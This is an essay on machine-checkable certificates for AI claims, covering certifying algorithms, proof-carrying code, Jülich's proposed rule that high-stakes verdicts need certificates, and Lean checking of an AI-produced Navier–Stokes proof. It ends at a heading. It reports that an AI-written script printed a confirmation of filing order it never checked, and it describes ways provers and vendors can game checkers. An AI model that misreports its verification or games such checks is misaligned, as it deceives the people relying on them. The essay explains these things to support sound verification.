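# Machine-checkable warrants for AI claims in public deliberation

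## What a checkable certificate is and what it means to contest one

A machine-checkable warrant is a reason for a claim, written in a form that a computer program can check. The idea comes from computer science, where programs have long produced evidence along with their answers so that users do not have to trust the programs. Researchers now propose the same for AI systems, which answer questions on public matters in fluent sentences that most readers cannot verify or refute.

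Suppose a city is deciding whether to keep a trial bus lane, and a resident asks an AI assistant how the trial went. The assistant replies, "The new bus lane cut journey times by 12%." A neighbour doubts it. The assistant could attach a link to the transport authority's table, the timings with the calculation, a margin of error, or the record of an argument in which a second AI system challenged the figure. Any of these would give the neighbour something to examine besides the assistant's reputation, but they establish quite different things.

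### Warrants, certificates and checkers

In the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 account of argument, anyone who makes a claim must justify it when challenged (Verheij 2009, *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*). A doubter may ask "What have you got to go on?" to request data, and "How do you get there?" to request the warrant, Toulmin's term for a general rule that licenses the step from data to claim. In Toulmin's example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the datum is that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that someone born there will generally be a British subject. "Generally" leaves room for exceptions, such as people with foreign parents. Hitchcock (2002) stresses in *Toulmin's Warrants* that the warrant is a rule rather than another premise, because it would apply equally to Jane or George from Bermuda.

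For the bus lane, the data are bus timings from before and after the change. The warrant is something like "if buses run faster after a change to the road, and nothing else relevant changed, we may attribute the improvement to the road change". The neighbour can accept every timing and still challenge the warrant, for instance by pointing out that the schools were on holiday during the second set of measurements. In a looser sense, which is more useful for AI claims, a warrant is whatever entitles the speaker to make the claim, including both the data and the rule.

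A certificate is an object attached to a claim that sets out the claim's warrant in a form others can check. The checker is the program or procedure that accepts or rejects the certificate by checking it against a specification, which is an exact statement, a rule or a body of reference data.

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding it, because the checker doesn't have to try the wrong candidates. Take the claim that 1,022,117 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Someone who tries dividing it by each prime in order will fail 168 times before reaching 1,009, which divides it. A person who is given the factors 1,009 and 1,013 can confirm the claim with one multiplication.

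The specification here is that two whole numbers, both greater than 1, multiply to 1,022,117. A checker is sound if it accepts a certificate only when the certified claim holds under the specification. Omitting even one condition can make a checker unsound. Without "both greater than 1", it would accept 1 × 13 as proof that 13 is composite. A scheme is complete if every claim that meets the specification has a certificate the checker accepts. This scheme is complete because every composite number has a suitable pair of factors, although the pair may be extremely hard to find for a very large number. A failed check doesn't show that the claim is false. If the assistant offers 1,009 and 1,011, the checker rejects the pair, but 1,022,117 is still composite.

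The opposite claim, that a number is prime, needs a cleverer certificate. In a paper published in February 2026, Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, recount a dialogue in which a user asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether N = 474,397,531 is prime. The system wrote a short program that tried every divisor up to about 21,781, and answered yes. A sceptic would still have to trust that program. Pressed further, the system produced a Pratt certificate, which has two parts. One is the factorisation N − 1 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³. The other is a number, a = 46,305,020, with these properties:

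- a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by N;
- a^((N−1)/p) does not leave remainder 1, for any of the primes p = 2, 3, 5 and 251.

Together these conditions guarantee that the powers of a leave N − 1 different remainders before they repeat, none of which shares a factor with N. Only a prime has that many such remainders. Checking the conditions takes five exponentiations, each of about thirty squarings, and the sceptic can do them on any machine without relying on the AI system's reasoning.

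### Certifying algorithms and proof-carrying code

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) presents the general theory. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y. A certifying algorithm also returns a certificate w, and a separate checker decides whether w proves that y is correct for x.

Mehlhorn and Näher, who led the development of LEDA, a popular library of algorithms, trace their interest in certificates to an embarrassing bug. In 1991 LEDA's developers added a test for whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on a flat sheet without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a network that the program had declared non-planar, along with a planar drawing of it. The underlying algorithm was correct and had a published proof, but the programmer had implemented it incorrectly, and the two needed some days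 to find the mistake. They concluded that a program answering such a question should give more than a yes or no. In the repaired version, "yes" comes with a description of a crossing-free layout, and "no" comes with a piece of the network containing one of two small patterns that are impossible to draw without a crossing.

A user of that test has to understand why the pattern rules out a drawing (soundness), which takes a paragraph to explain. Only the program's designers need the much harder theorem that every non-planar network contains one of the two patterns (completeness). Checkers also tend to be short. In LEDA, the planarity program ran to 900 lines and its checkers to 130. The program for pairing off as many points of a network as possible ran to 280 lines and its checker to 26.

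A certificate gives the doubter a guarantee about one answer, but the program may still be wrong on the next input. Some certificates are also conditional. To show that a number is missing from a sorted list, a program can point to two neighbouring entries between which the number would have to fall. This proves the answer right only if the list really is sorted, and confirming that would take far longer than the search did. Certificates for figures computed from public data are conditional too. A certificate can show that 12% follows from the timings, but not that the timings were recorded properly.

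Proof-carrying code applied a similar idea between parties with reason to distrust each other. Necula and Lee asked how the kernel, the core of an operating system, could safely run code from an untrusted source in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). Necula gave a fuller account in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997).

1. The party that will run the code publishes a safety policy, for example a rule about which parts of memory foreign code may read or write.
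2. A mechanical procedure turns the code and the policy into a logical statement. If the statement is true, the code never breaks the policy.
3. The supplier proves the statement and sends the proof along with the code.
4. The recipient derives the statement again from the code that actually arrived, and checks the proof against it.

The fourth step stops a supplier from attaching a valid proof of something else. If someone alters the code in transit, either the proof no longer fits or the altered code still obeys the policy, in which case the recipient has lost nothing. In Necula and Lee's experiments with small programs that sort network traffic, the check took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the recipient had to run it only once. Producing proofs was difficult, and Necula and Lee called automating it one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

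Certificates have since become routine in at least one field, SAT solving. SAT solvers are programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and engineers use them to verify hardware and software. In their report on a June 2025 seminar, published in Dagstuhl Reports (2025), Bjørner, Heule and colleagues call it a "dirty little secret" that solvers of this general kind are sometimes wrong. SAT solvers now output a proof as standard, and a small program checks it. Some of these checkers have themselves been formally verified. Anyone who keeps the problem, the answer and the proof can audit the result years later without the solver.

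### Confidence scores, explanations and seals

AI products already attach several things to their answers that look like certificates and do a different job.

A confidence score reports how sure a system is. If the assistant adds "90% confident" to its bus-lane claim, the neighbour has another assertion but nothing to check. Someone with a long record of the system's scores and how its claims turned out could test whether it is right nine times in ten when it reports 90%. That test is useful, but it measures the system's average performance and would not tell the neighbour whether this particular claim is correct.

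An explanation describes how a system reached its answer. Bowers and Ludäscher cite research showing that the written reasoning of language models is often unfaithful to the process that produced the answer. Even a perfectly faithful record would not be enough to show that the answer is correct. McConnell and colleagues illustrate this with a program that offers the complete trace of its computation as a certificate. A checker can easily confirm that the trace is accurate, but to conclude that the answer is correct, the user would also have to know that the program's method is correct, which was already in doubt. Researchers in constraint programming, a branch of automated problem-solving, met a related problem when they had solvers write out reasons for their conclusions. According to Dagstuhl Reports, the steps could be so expressive that no simple checker could verify them efficiently.

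A seal of approval shows who stands behind something. Digital signatures on software are the standard case, and Necula thought them weak because of their "dependency on personal authority", since trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act in bad faith. AI developers are now working on their own seals. The research organisation FAR.AI, in a page for the *AViD Workshop 2026*, quotes a commitment by Anthropic to build a prototype for "signing" model outputs, so that others can attribute them to a specific set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Such a signature provides useful provenance, a record of where a claim came from. It could prove beyond dispute that a particular model produced the sentence about the bus lane, even if that sentence were false.

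### The specification gap

A certificate supports only the statement it certifies, which may not be the one users care about. McConnell and colleagues mention a common pitfall in checking a program that sorts lists, which is to check only that the output is in order. A program that returned "1, 2, 3" for every list would pass that check, so the checker must also confirm that the output contains the same items as the input. The faulty checker is sound for its specification, "the output is in order", but that specification leaves out part of what the users wanted.

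The specification gap is the difference between the specification and what the public takes the claim to mean. One extra line closes the gap for sorting, but it is much wider for the bus lane. A precise specification might read: "the mean recorded journey time of buses on route 14, on weekdays between 7 and 10 a.m., was 12% lower in March to May of this year than in the same months of last year." A certificate could establish that completely, with the mean falling from 25 minutes to 22. Most people who read the assistant's sentence will take it to mean more than this. They may think "journey times" includes car journeys, which may have become slower. Because the sentence doesn't specify any hours, they may think it applies to the evening. "Cut" also means that the bus lane caused the drop, while the specification only compares two averages.

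I would not want a longer specification to count as the whole remedy.

 Spelling out every condition narrows the gap on paper, but the short sentence is the one that people repeat at the council meeting.

### Checkable and contestable

A claim is checkable if some procedure accepts or rejects its certificate. To contest a claim is to challenge it, or its certificate, in a way that can change the claim's standing. A complaint that requires the transport authority to correct its table contests the claim, but an angry reply under the assistant's answer does not.

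Proof-carrying code is checkable without being contestable. Anyone can run the validator and get the same result. But the recipient alone decides what counts as safe, and a programmer whose harmless code breaks the published policy has no way to appeal.

Court cases are the reverse. Bowers and Ludäscher use *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, in which the US Supreme Court had to consider whether a disability-rights tester could sue a hotel over its website without intending to stay there. Each side answered the other's brief, outside groups joined in, and the judges could change the result, but no program could settle the question. Bowers and Ludäscher had an AI system map 164 pages of briefs into 40 arguments, linked by 52 attacks and 40 relations of support. A script can confirm that every attack points at an argument that exists, but lawyers still have to judge whether the attack is any good.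 The AI system wrote the script, which also prints a confirmation that the arguments respect the order of filing, although it never compares the order of any two briefs. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to inspect the code and judge for themselves, which is sensible whenever a checker comes from the same source as the claim.

### Three questions and four families

Three questions matter for any certificate on a public claim: what it costs, how someone can game it, and who can challenge it.

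Certificates create work for at least two parties, the one that produces the certificate and the one that checks it. McConnell and colleagues found the extra work negligible for some problems. But certifying planarity multiplied the running time by between 2 and 10, and for a few problems the best certifying method they knew scaled worse than the ordinary one. Certifying a public claim also requires collecting data and agreeing on a specification, which is probably most of the work.

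Gaming a certificate means satisfying the checker, or a person who relies on it, when the claim does not deserve the trust it gains. A sound checker does not prevent this if the specification is poor. For example, an assistant, or whoever instructs it, could pick the three months in which the buses ran fastest and attach a valid certificate.

McConnell and colleagues expect a user who challenges a certificate to understand why it proves the answer and to be satisfied that the checker is correct. This is easy enough for a programmer but may be difficult for a layperson, someone without training in the claim's subject or in the checking method. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually use certificates.

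The certificates available for AI claims fall into four families. A formal proof derives a claim from stated rules in steps that a program can verify one at a time. A cited source is a document or dataset where the reader can look for the claim. A statistical or numerical bound limits how far a figure or error rate can stray under stated assumptions. An argument transcript records the case for and against a claim so that a judge can decide between them. An assistant without an adequate certificate can abstain, which means neither asserting nor denying the claim. One proposed rule would require it to abstain when the stakes are high.

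## A proposed rule: no certificate, no verdict

Michael Jülich's *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes this rule for high-stakes matters such as elections, welfare and credit decisions, and medical triage. An AI system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that others can inspect and contest. Otherwise, it must answer "Undetermined" and give a reason. Research settings, where experts test a model's output before anyone relies on it, fall outside the rule's main purpose, and an automatic brake must act too quickly to wait for a certificate.

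The paper first appeared in March 2026, and Jülich has since rewritten much of it. The March version is simpler, and several later changes fix faults in it.

### The democratic argument

Jülich argues that a chatbot without a certificate should withhold its verdict on a political scandal, even if it is right about such scandals nineteen times out of twenty. Citizens of a democracy settle public questions by giving one another reasons, and a reason has to be something the other side can examine and reject. The paper draws here on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who makes a claim in public owes others grounds for it when they ask. A fluent verdict from a machine gives a conclusion without those grounds. Jülich thinks such verdicts are politically dangerous even when they are well calibrated, meaning right as often as their stated confidence implies, because people absorb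 them passively and stop working out justifications together.

One could reply that people already rely on many verdicts they can't check, and that an accurate chatbot would leave many voters better informed than they are now. Jülich's answer to this depends on real users becoming passive when given bare verdicts and inquiring when given an abstention with reasons. The paper argues for both claims but doesn't measure either. A narrower point doesn't depend on them. If a machine tells thousands of people that an official is corrupt, the official and the public should be able to find out the grounds for the accusation and have somewhere to object.

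### What the rule borrows from Brouwer

L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who founded intuitionism early in the twentieth century, held that a mathematical statement is true only once someone has constructed a proof of it. Most mathematicians hold that every such statement is true or false, whether or not anyone can tell which.

Someone who finds a hundred consecutive sevens in the decimals of π may assert that such a run exists, and someone who derives a contradiction from assuming it exists may deny it. Searching a trillion digits without finding the run justifies neither, since it could start at the next digit. Until somebody has one proof or the other, an intuitionist will not even assert "the run exists or it doesn't", because a proof of "P or not P" must consist of a proof of P or a proof of not-P.

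Jülich applies this discipline, originally about truth, to assertions. A cabinet secretary either took bribes or did not, whatever a chatbot can show. But the chatbot needs one kind of certificate to assert that the secretary did and another kind to deny it, and lacking the first does not give it the second. "Undetermined" therefore describes what the system is entitled to say, not a third option between true and false.

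### The certificate and the contract

Jülich's certificate has eight fields.

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Type | The kind of certificate, for example formal, institutional or both |
| Claim | The exact statement that the certificate supports |
| Witness | The item that does the proving, such as a guaranteed range for a number |
| Assumptions | What has to hold for the witness to count |
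| Scope | The cases, jurisdiction and period to which the certificate applies |
| Record time | The date of the public record that the system consulted |
| System time | The date of the AI system's configuration |
| Provenance | How the certificate came about, from which sources and software versions |

The two dates matter separately because the public record and the software can change independently. A court might acquit someone, which changes the record, or the vendor might update the model, after which the old witness describes a system that nobody runs any more.

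Jülich distinguishes a claim about the world, such as that the secretary engaged in serious corruption, from the warrant-claim that, under a declared standard, the public record at a given date entitles the system to say so. The claim field holds the warrant-claim, which is narrower than most people would expect, and this is the claim the certificate supports.

It does so relative to a deployment contract, a set of parameters that the operator has to declare in advance:

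- the scope, meaning which questions the system covers;
- the rules for producing and checking numerical witnesses, with the date of the system's configuration;
- a computing budget and a maximum number of rounds in which the system may try to tighten a range;
- the evidential standard, the threshold for asserting a claim, and the date of the record.

An auditor must be able to run the check, so the operator's own word is never enough. Under the March version, a certificate was adequate if the check accepted it and its scope fell within the contract's. A genuine committee report about a different lease awarded by the same secretary could pass that test, so the revised version also requires the certificate to fit the case in question. When the evidence is a report in ordinary prose, the revised version also requires an institution or an accountable checker, not the model that extracted the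 finding, to confirm that the report supports the claim.

A system that abstains has to display a reason code. The March version has four:

- **U-EVIDENCE**: public sources exist, but they do not yet justify either verdict.
- **U-SCOPE**: something about scope, identity, provenance or eligibility fails or resists checking.
- **U-MODEL**: the numerical range includes values on both sides of the threshold.
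- **U-COMPUTE**: the system used up its budget without finding a witness.

Someone who receives a code can work out who might be able to change the answer. Journalists or a committee of inquiry can supply evidence, but only the operator can increase the budget.

One of Jülich's smaller examples shows how strict the rule is. A user asks whether a minister has a conviction for bribery, and the system searches the court registry and finds nothing. Under the rule, the system can answer no only if somebody has certified that the registry is complete for that jurisdiction and period, and that the search would have matched any recorded form of the minister's name. Otherwise it has to abstain, even though most people would take the empty search as a no.

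The March rule also had no instruction for cases with conflicting certificates. It returned "Asserted" if an adequate certificate supported the claim and "Denied" if one supported the opposite, but a case could have both, as when a committee finds a bribe and a court finds none. The revision adds a fifth code, U-CONFLICT, for these cases, and the system abstains. The revision also broadens U-SCOPE into U-ADEQUACY.

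### The secretary and the oil leases

Jülich illustrates the rule with an invented scandal loosely based on Teapot Dome, the 1920s American affair over bribes and oil leases. Brat Fable, a cabinet secretary, has leased federal oil reserves on very favourable terms, and there are rumours of loans and gifts from oil executives. Citizens ask a chatbot called Tooth Social whether Fable is corrupt.

In the March version, the chatbot's answer depends on a score for the corruption claim and a threshold of 0.7 that some institution has set. The system has only a range, [ℓ, u], that is guaranteed to contain the score. If the lower end ℓ is at or above 0.7, the status is Asserted. If the upper end u is below 0.7, the status is Denied. Otherwise, it is Undetermined.

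| State of the record | Range | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations and some supporting reports | [0.42, 0.81] | Undetermined |
| A congressional inquiry reports that Fable took payments for the leases | [0.76, 0.84] | Asserted |
| Alternatively, the report and later court proceedings exonerate Fable | [0.12, 0.29] | Denied |

At the first stage, a conventional chatbot might reply that corruption is "likely", and many people would take that as a verdict. Tooth Social instead has to say that it is not entitled to assert or deny the claim, and list what could change the claim's status, such as audited contracts, correspondence or sworn testimony.

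The upper end of the range rises from 0.81 to 0.84 between the first two stages because the record changed and the system started a fresh certification. When the system calculates more precisely from the same record, the new range must lie inside the old one, so further calculation cannot reverse a verdict of Asserted or Denied. A change in the public record can still reverse a verdict that rests on it.

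### What "Denied" denies

Jülich does not consider the range [0.55, 0.65]. The rule returns Denied for this range because its upper end is below 0.7. Yet if 0.5 stands for evenly balanced evidence, every value in the range leans towards corruption. With a vaguer range, such as [0.50, 0.75], the system would have to abstain. Narrowing that range to [0.55, 0.65] therefore lets the system deny the charge, even though the narrower range shows more clearly that the evidence leans towards it.

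Suppose a second citizen asks whether Fable is innocent of serious corruption. If the score for innocence is one minus the score for guilt, as it would be if the scores were probabilities, its range is [0.35, 0.45] and the rule returns Denied again. Fable must be either guilty or innocent, so "Denied" cannot mean "false". The problem also arises at the first stage of Jülich's story, where the range [0.42, 0.81] for guilt becomes [0.19, 0.58] for innocence. A chatbot that abstains on whether Fable is guilty would then deny that Fable is innocent.

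The formal definitions support the weaker reading of "Denied", on which the system rejects only the statement that the score reaches 0.7. This means that the claim lacks the required support. But a citizen who asks whether the secretary is corrupt and reads "Denied" will almost certainly take it as a no, so the ambiguity of this one word could make a guilty official look innocent.

A second threshold would fix the arithmetic. If the system could deny only when the whole range lay at or below 0.3, then [0.12, 0.29] would still give Denied, [0.55, 0.65] would give Undetermined, and the answers about guilt and innocence would always agree. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a system that coordinates AI agents for scientific research, instead requires a refutation certificate for "fail", and a separate checker has to accept it. A claim with neither a proof nor a refutation is inconclusive. This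 helps prevent a missing proof from being treated as a disproof, but it would not fix Fable's case by itself. If the statement under test is "the score is at least 0.7", an upper bound of 0.65 refutes it. The system has to test the statement about the secretary instead.

Jülich moves in that direction in the revision. It states openly that Denied rejects the test the system applied, and that the system may present this as a denial of corruption only if the declared standard contains an explicit rule for negative verdicts. It also drops the overall score and breaks "serious corruption" into parts, all of which need support:

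- Fable held office;
- Fable awarded the leases;
- Fable received a benefit;
- the leases were below market value;
- the benefit was worth at least $500,000;
- Fable granted the leases in exchange for it.

Numbers now appear only where there is something to measure. Partial records first put the benefit between $300,000 and $800,000, which left that part unresolved until subpoenaed records put the benefit between $760,000 and $840,000.

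A denial is much harder to obtain under this scheme. Suppose the records had shown a gift worth between $350,000 and $450,000. That gift would be too small, but Fable could have taken another one. Even refuting every documented gift would not be enough for a denial, which requires a certificate that rules out every way of meeting the definition.

### The design lemma

An impatient user might want a system that always answers yes or no and always attaches a sound certificate. Jülich's design lemma describes what such a system would amount to. Let p be a property that each case either has or lacks, and let Σ be the set of cases that the system covers. Assume the following:

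1. For every case x in Σ, the system stops within its budget and answers Asserted or Denied.
2. Every Asserted comes with a certificate that the checker accepts and that establishes p(x). Every Denied comes with one that the checker accepts and that establishes not-p(x).

Then p is decidable on Σ, which means some procedure stops on every case in Σ and gives the right answer with a proof of it.

*Proof.* Given a case x, run the system. By the first assumption, it stops and answers Asserted or Denied. Run the checker on the attached certificate. By the second assumption, the checker accepts, and the certificate establishes the corresponding side. Report that side together with the certificate. Since the system and the checker both stop, this procedure stops on every case in Σ, and its answer is always right. ∎

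The system was therefore already the decision procedure. Jülich calls the result "intentionally elementary". It holds in both ordinary logic and Brouwer's, applies to any program, and needs only a checker that always finishes. The March statement assumes too little, because it states the second condition only for Asserted. A program that answered Denied to every question and attached nothing would satisfy that version without deciding anything. The revision states the condition for both Asserted and Denied.

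The contrapositive of the lemma is that if no procedure can settle every case in Σ with a proof within the budget, then no system can both answer every question yes or no and back every answer with a sound certificate. Designers must therefore issue some verdicts without certificates, treat a failure to prove a claim as a denial, remove the difficult cases from the scope, or let the system abstain. The lemma does not determine which option to choose. Abstention is required only if one accepts the democratic argument for certificates and wants to keep the scope unchanged.

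The lemma also barely applies to the oil-lease scandal. A computer stores a score with finitely many digits, so comparing 0.63 with 0.7 is trivial. The comparison becomes difficult only if the contract requires a guarantee that holds despite rounding errors and small changes in the input. A congressional committee's finding also does not establish corruption in the sense the proof requires, because a court may later find the opposite. Jülich acknowledges this in the revision, which uses the scandal only to illustrate how the rule operates and applies the lemma to cleaner predicates.

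### Scores and thresholds

Suppose the chatbot's certificate guarantees that its score for Fable lies between 0.76 and 0.84. Methods for bounding a neural network's output, or a statistical method such as conformal prediction, might supply such a range. But the guarantee covers only the model's score, so a model trained on slanted reporting could give an honest official 0.8 with very tight bounds.

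Jülich accepts this. According to the paper, a certificate shows only that the system's statement follows from its declared bounds and the specified public record, and it can't make up for bad evidence or biased training. The paper's reply is that a numerical witness never suffices alone, because an adequate certificate must also cite public records with proper standing. That helps, but the March version never explains how a committee's report moves the range from [0.42, 0.81] to [0.76, 0.84]. Presumably the model does it, and a suspicious citizen would want to inspect exactly that step. The dollar figures in the revision are better, since a critic can answer one appraisal with another.

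Someone also has to choose the threshold, and that choice can decide the verdict. With the range [0.55, 0.65], a threshold of 0.55 or lower gives Asserted, one above 0.55 and up to 0.65 gives Undetermined, and one above 0.65 gives Denied. Raising the threshold by little more than 0.1 can therefore change the verdict from Asserted to Denied on the same evidence.

Jülich agrees that mathematics cannot set this number and leaves it to legal, democratic or professional bodies. The rule's claimed benefit is that it takes the threshold out of the model's weights and puts it where people can argue about it. In the revised story, a citizen accepts the committee's finding and then asks who set the limit at $500,000, and on what grounds. A legislature could debate that question, but I doubt the public could usefully debate whether 0.7 is the right threshold for corruption. Even with better units, people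 may not be able to agree. Jülich says in a footnote that finding a consensus threshold for high-stakes claims in deeply polarised settings rivals AI alignment in complexity.

### Gaming the rule

A vendor can look good under the contract in several ways. Jülich imagines two versions of Tooth Social whose abstention rates drop by the same amount. One operator found documents that resolved some of the undecided questions, while the other ruled that any question needing a congressional finding was out of scope. A reader could not tell the difference from the published rates alone.

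A vendor that wants to avoid trouble with powerful politicians could also set the computing budget so low that questions about them rarely get an answer. Each abstention would carry an accurate U-COMPUTE code, and no single user would have reason to suspect anything. Jülich proposes having outsiders audit the contract and control changes to it, logging out-of-scope questions separately from abstentions, and counting each reason code so that patterns show up. This seems right as far as it goes, but it means that trusting any one "Undetermined" depends on someone inspecting the logs of thousands of others.

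Officials can exploit the rule by withholding evidence. As long as Fable keeps the transfer records hidden, the correct answer is U-EVIDENCE, and the chatbot gives no verdict on the main charge. The abstention does at least identify the missing records, so journalists and committees know what to demand.

The rule governs assertions and denials, but a chatbot can do a lot of damage through insinuation, for example by listing a secretary's meetings with oil executives without adding a verdict. The revision requires certificates for such descriptive statements too, but concedes that the choice and presentation of certified facts can still shape what people conclude. It also doesn't solve the more basic problem of recognising which sentences make which claims. In Jülich's design, an ordinary language model writes the text, and a second layer blocks verdicts that lack a certificate. That layer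 has to identify the claims first, and Jülich does not offer a method for doing this in open-ended conversation.

### The cost of abstaining

A system under this rule would abstain often, because guaranteed ranges for the output of large networks tend to be wide and tightening them takes a lot of computing. Jülich argues that frequent abstention usually reflects weak evidence or loose bounds, and that unwarranted confidence does more harm than restraint in high-stakes matters. But Jülich also admits that frustrated users may go back to fluent models without such a constraint, in which case the rule would improve one chatbot's conduct but make that chatbot less relevant. To address this, Jülich calls for abstentions that engage and educate people, and leaves their design to future research.

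No direct reply to the paper seems to have been published, but related work gives some idea of how many answers a certificate requirement can block. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports a test on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. A certificate check caught every contradiction planted in the material, with a false-block rate of 6.4%. A simpler filter based on text similarity could catch as many only with a false-block rate of 26.6%. So a well-designed check need not block many answers. But the test used planted contradictions in encyclopaedic text, and questions about a politician's conduct would probably produce many more abstentions, most of them for lack of evidence.

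Abstentions are also likely to fall more often on people whom the data represent or measure poorly. An "Undetermined" is a disappointment for someone who asks a chatbot about a scandal, but it may mean weeks of delay or extra scrutiny for someone applying for benefits. Jülich wants operators to track abstention rates by group and guarantee a quick route to a further decision. That would turn many abstentions into work for human officials, and the paper notes that many institutions lack the expertise or money to run such a regime at all.

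### Who may inspect and who may challenge

Jülich calls the certificates publicly inspectable, but members of the public need not be able to follow them. Inspection may mean direct access for everyone or review by an institution under confidentiality rules. The formal requirement is a procedure that an auditor can run. In practice, most citizens would rely on delegated experts, much as they rely on accountants to read a company's books. In the March version, however, Jülich says that the information must be compressed into a form ordinary users can realistically use, and admits that the proposal remains idealised on this point.

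Delegation is reasonable for a numerical bound. A citizen who doubts the bound can ask an auditor to rerun the check, and it doesn't matter much who runs it. Delegation is less satisfactory for choosing the standard, where the citizen's own judgement is supposed to count.

The March version sets out a minimum procedure under which affected parties, authorised auditors or both may challenge whether the witness is valid, whether the scope and assumptions fit the case, and whether the provenance is in order. If a challenge succeeds, the operator must withdraw or reverse the verdict, publish a revised certificate or reason, and record the change in a permanent log. The contest is real because it can change the claim's standing. But the words "or both" would allow a contract that admits only auditors, and the threshold is not listed as open to challenge, although the paper elsewhere presents an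 explicit threshold as a defence against technocratic control. In the revision, each contract must state who may ask for re-examination and whether they may challenge the evidence, the breakdown of the claim or the standard itself. A citizen who objects to the $500,000 limit would still have to raise that with the body that set it.

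## Computer-checked proofs: the Navier–Stokes announcement

In mathematics, AI systems now come closer than in any other field to meeting a demand as strict as Jülich's. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The company published an ordinary written proof and a version that a computer can check step by step. The computer-checkable version is probably the strongest certificate anyone has yet attached to an AI claim.

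The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, treating water or air as continuous and ignoring the molecules. Engineers use them for aircraft design and weather forecasts. For about ninety years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a flow that does. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force drives a vortex that spirals inward, shrinks and stretches. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms become enormous, but they cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth while the speed keeps growing.

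About 10,000 agents, running at once on a model that OpenAI had not released, reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and verify it. OpenAI ran this first check itself, but the Lean files are in its public repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, with instructions for repeating the check. Nobody therefore has to take the company's word for the mathematics, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

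### How Lean checks a proof

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, in *Lean*, introduces the method with a proof that 3 is odd. Slightly adapted, it takes two lines:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The `def` line defines a number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. In the `theorem` line, `odd 3` is the statement, and everything after `:=` is the proof. The proof uses 1 as the value of k, and Lean works out that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. Using 2 instead produces an error, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

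A large proof goes through the same stages.

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean, along with definitions of any terms that Lean's libraries lack.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof, usually as a series of short commands. Lean expands these into a proof term, a single object that contains every inference.
3. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, goes through the proof term and accepts it only if every step obeys the rules of the logic.
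4. On request, Lean lists the axioms, which are the assumptions that the proof uses without proving them.

A proof term can cover infinitely many cases. To show that every odd number has an odd square, it gives a recipe that turns the k in n = 2k + 1 into 2k² + 2k, the corresponding value for n². The kernel checks once that (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, without trying individual numbers.

Only Lean's kernel needs to be correct. Freer and Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms, which makes it well suited to proofs by AI. Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code divides the work in the same way. Even if the 10,000 agents had guessed or copied one another's mistakes, the kernel would still have rejected a faulty proof.

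Most Lean proofs rest on three standard axioms. `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat related objects as one object, just as 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick a member of any non-empty collection without specifying which. Together they imply "P or not P" for every statement P, a principle Brouwer rejected.

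A dishonest prover could add the desired theorem as a fourth axiom and then "prove" it in one line. A prover who is stuck can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* demonstrates with the theorem 2 = 2. The command `#print axioms` reveals both, because it lists any extra axiom by name and reports a `sorry` as `sorryAx`. For example, uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, which formalises an older and weaker kind of result about the Navier–Stokes equations, reports only the three standard axioms.

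### Checking a stranger's proof

An outsider who has installed Lean can check OpenAI's files with two commands. `lake exe cache get` downloads a prebuilt copy of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and `lake build` compiles the proof and runs the kernel on it. This works well if the supplier is honest, but a hostile supplier could tamper with the check, because Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation.

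Lean FRO's *Comparator*, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, is meant for that situation. The user supplies a "challenge" file, which states the theorem and has `sorry` where the proof should be. The other party supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator then does the following:

- it compiles both files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the user's computer;
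- it confirms that the two statements match, including every definition they depend on;
- it rejects the solution if the proof uses an axiom that the user has not permitted;
- it runs the whole solution through the kernel again.

Comparator checks definitions as well as the wording of the theorem, because a supplier could otherwise redefine "smooth" as something trivial and leave the wording untouched. Comparator's guarantee holds only if the user wrote the challenge file or has good reason to trust it. OpenAI wrote the challenge files in its repository, so a sceptic who runs Comparator on them learns only that OpenAI proved the statement it wrote. The sceptic must still read that statement or write another.

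Some challenges are still easy to game. Suppose a solver must settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers, by filling in "true" or "false" and proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. The solver can instead fill in "the Riemann hypothesis", prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, and pass every automatic test. Comparator's documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a solver fills in a definition.

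### False proofs that Lean accepted

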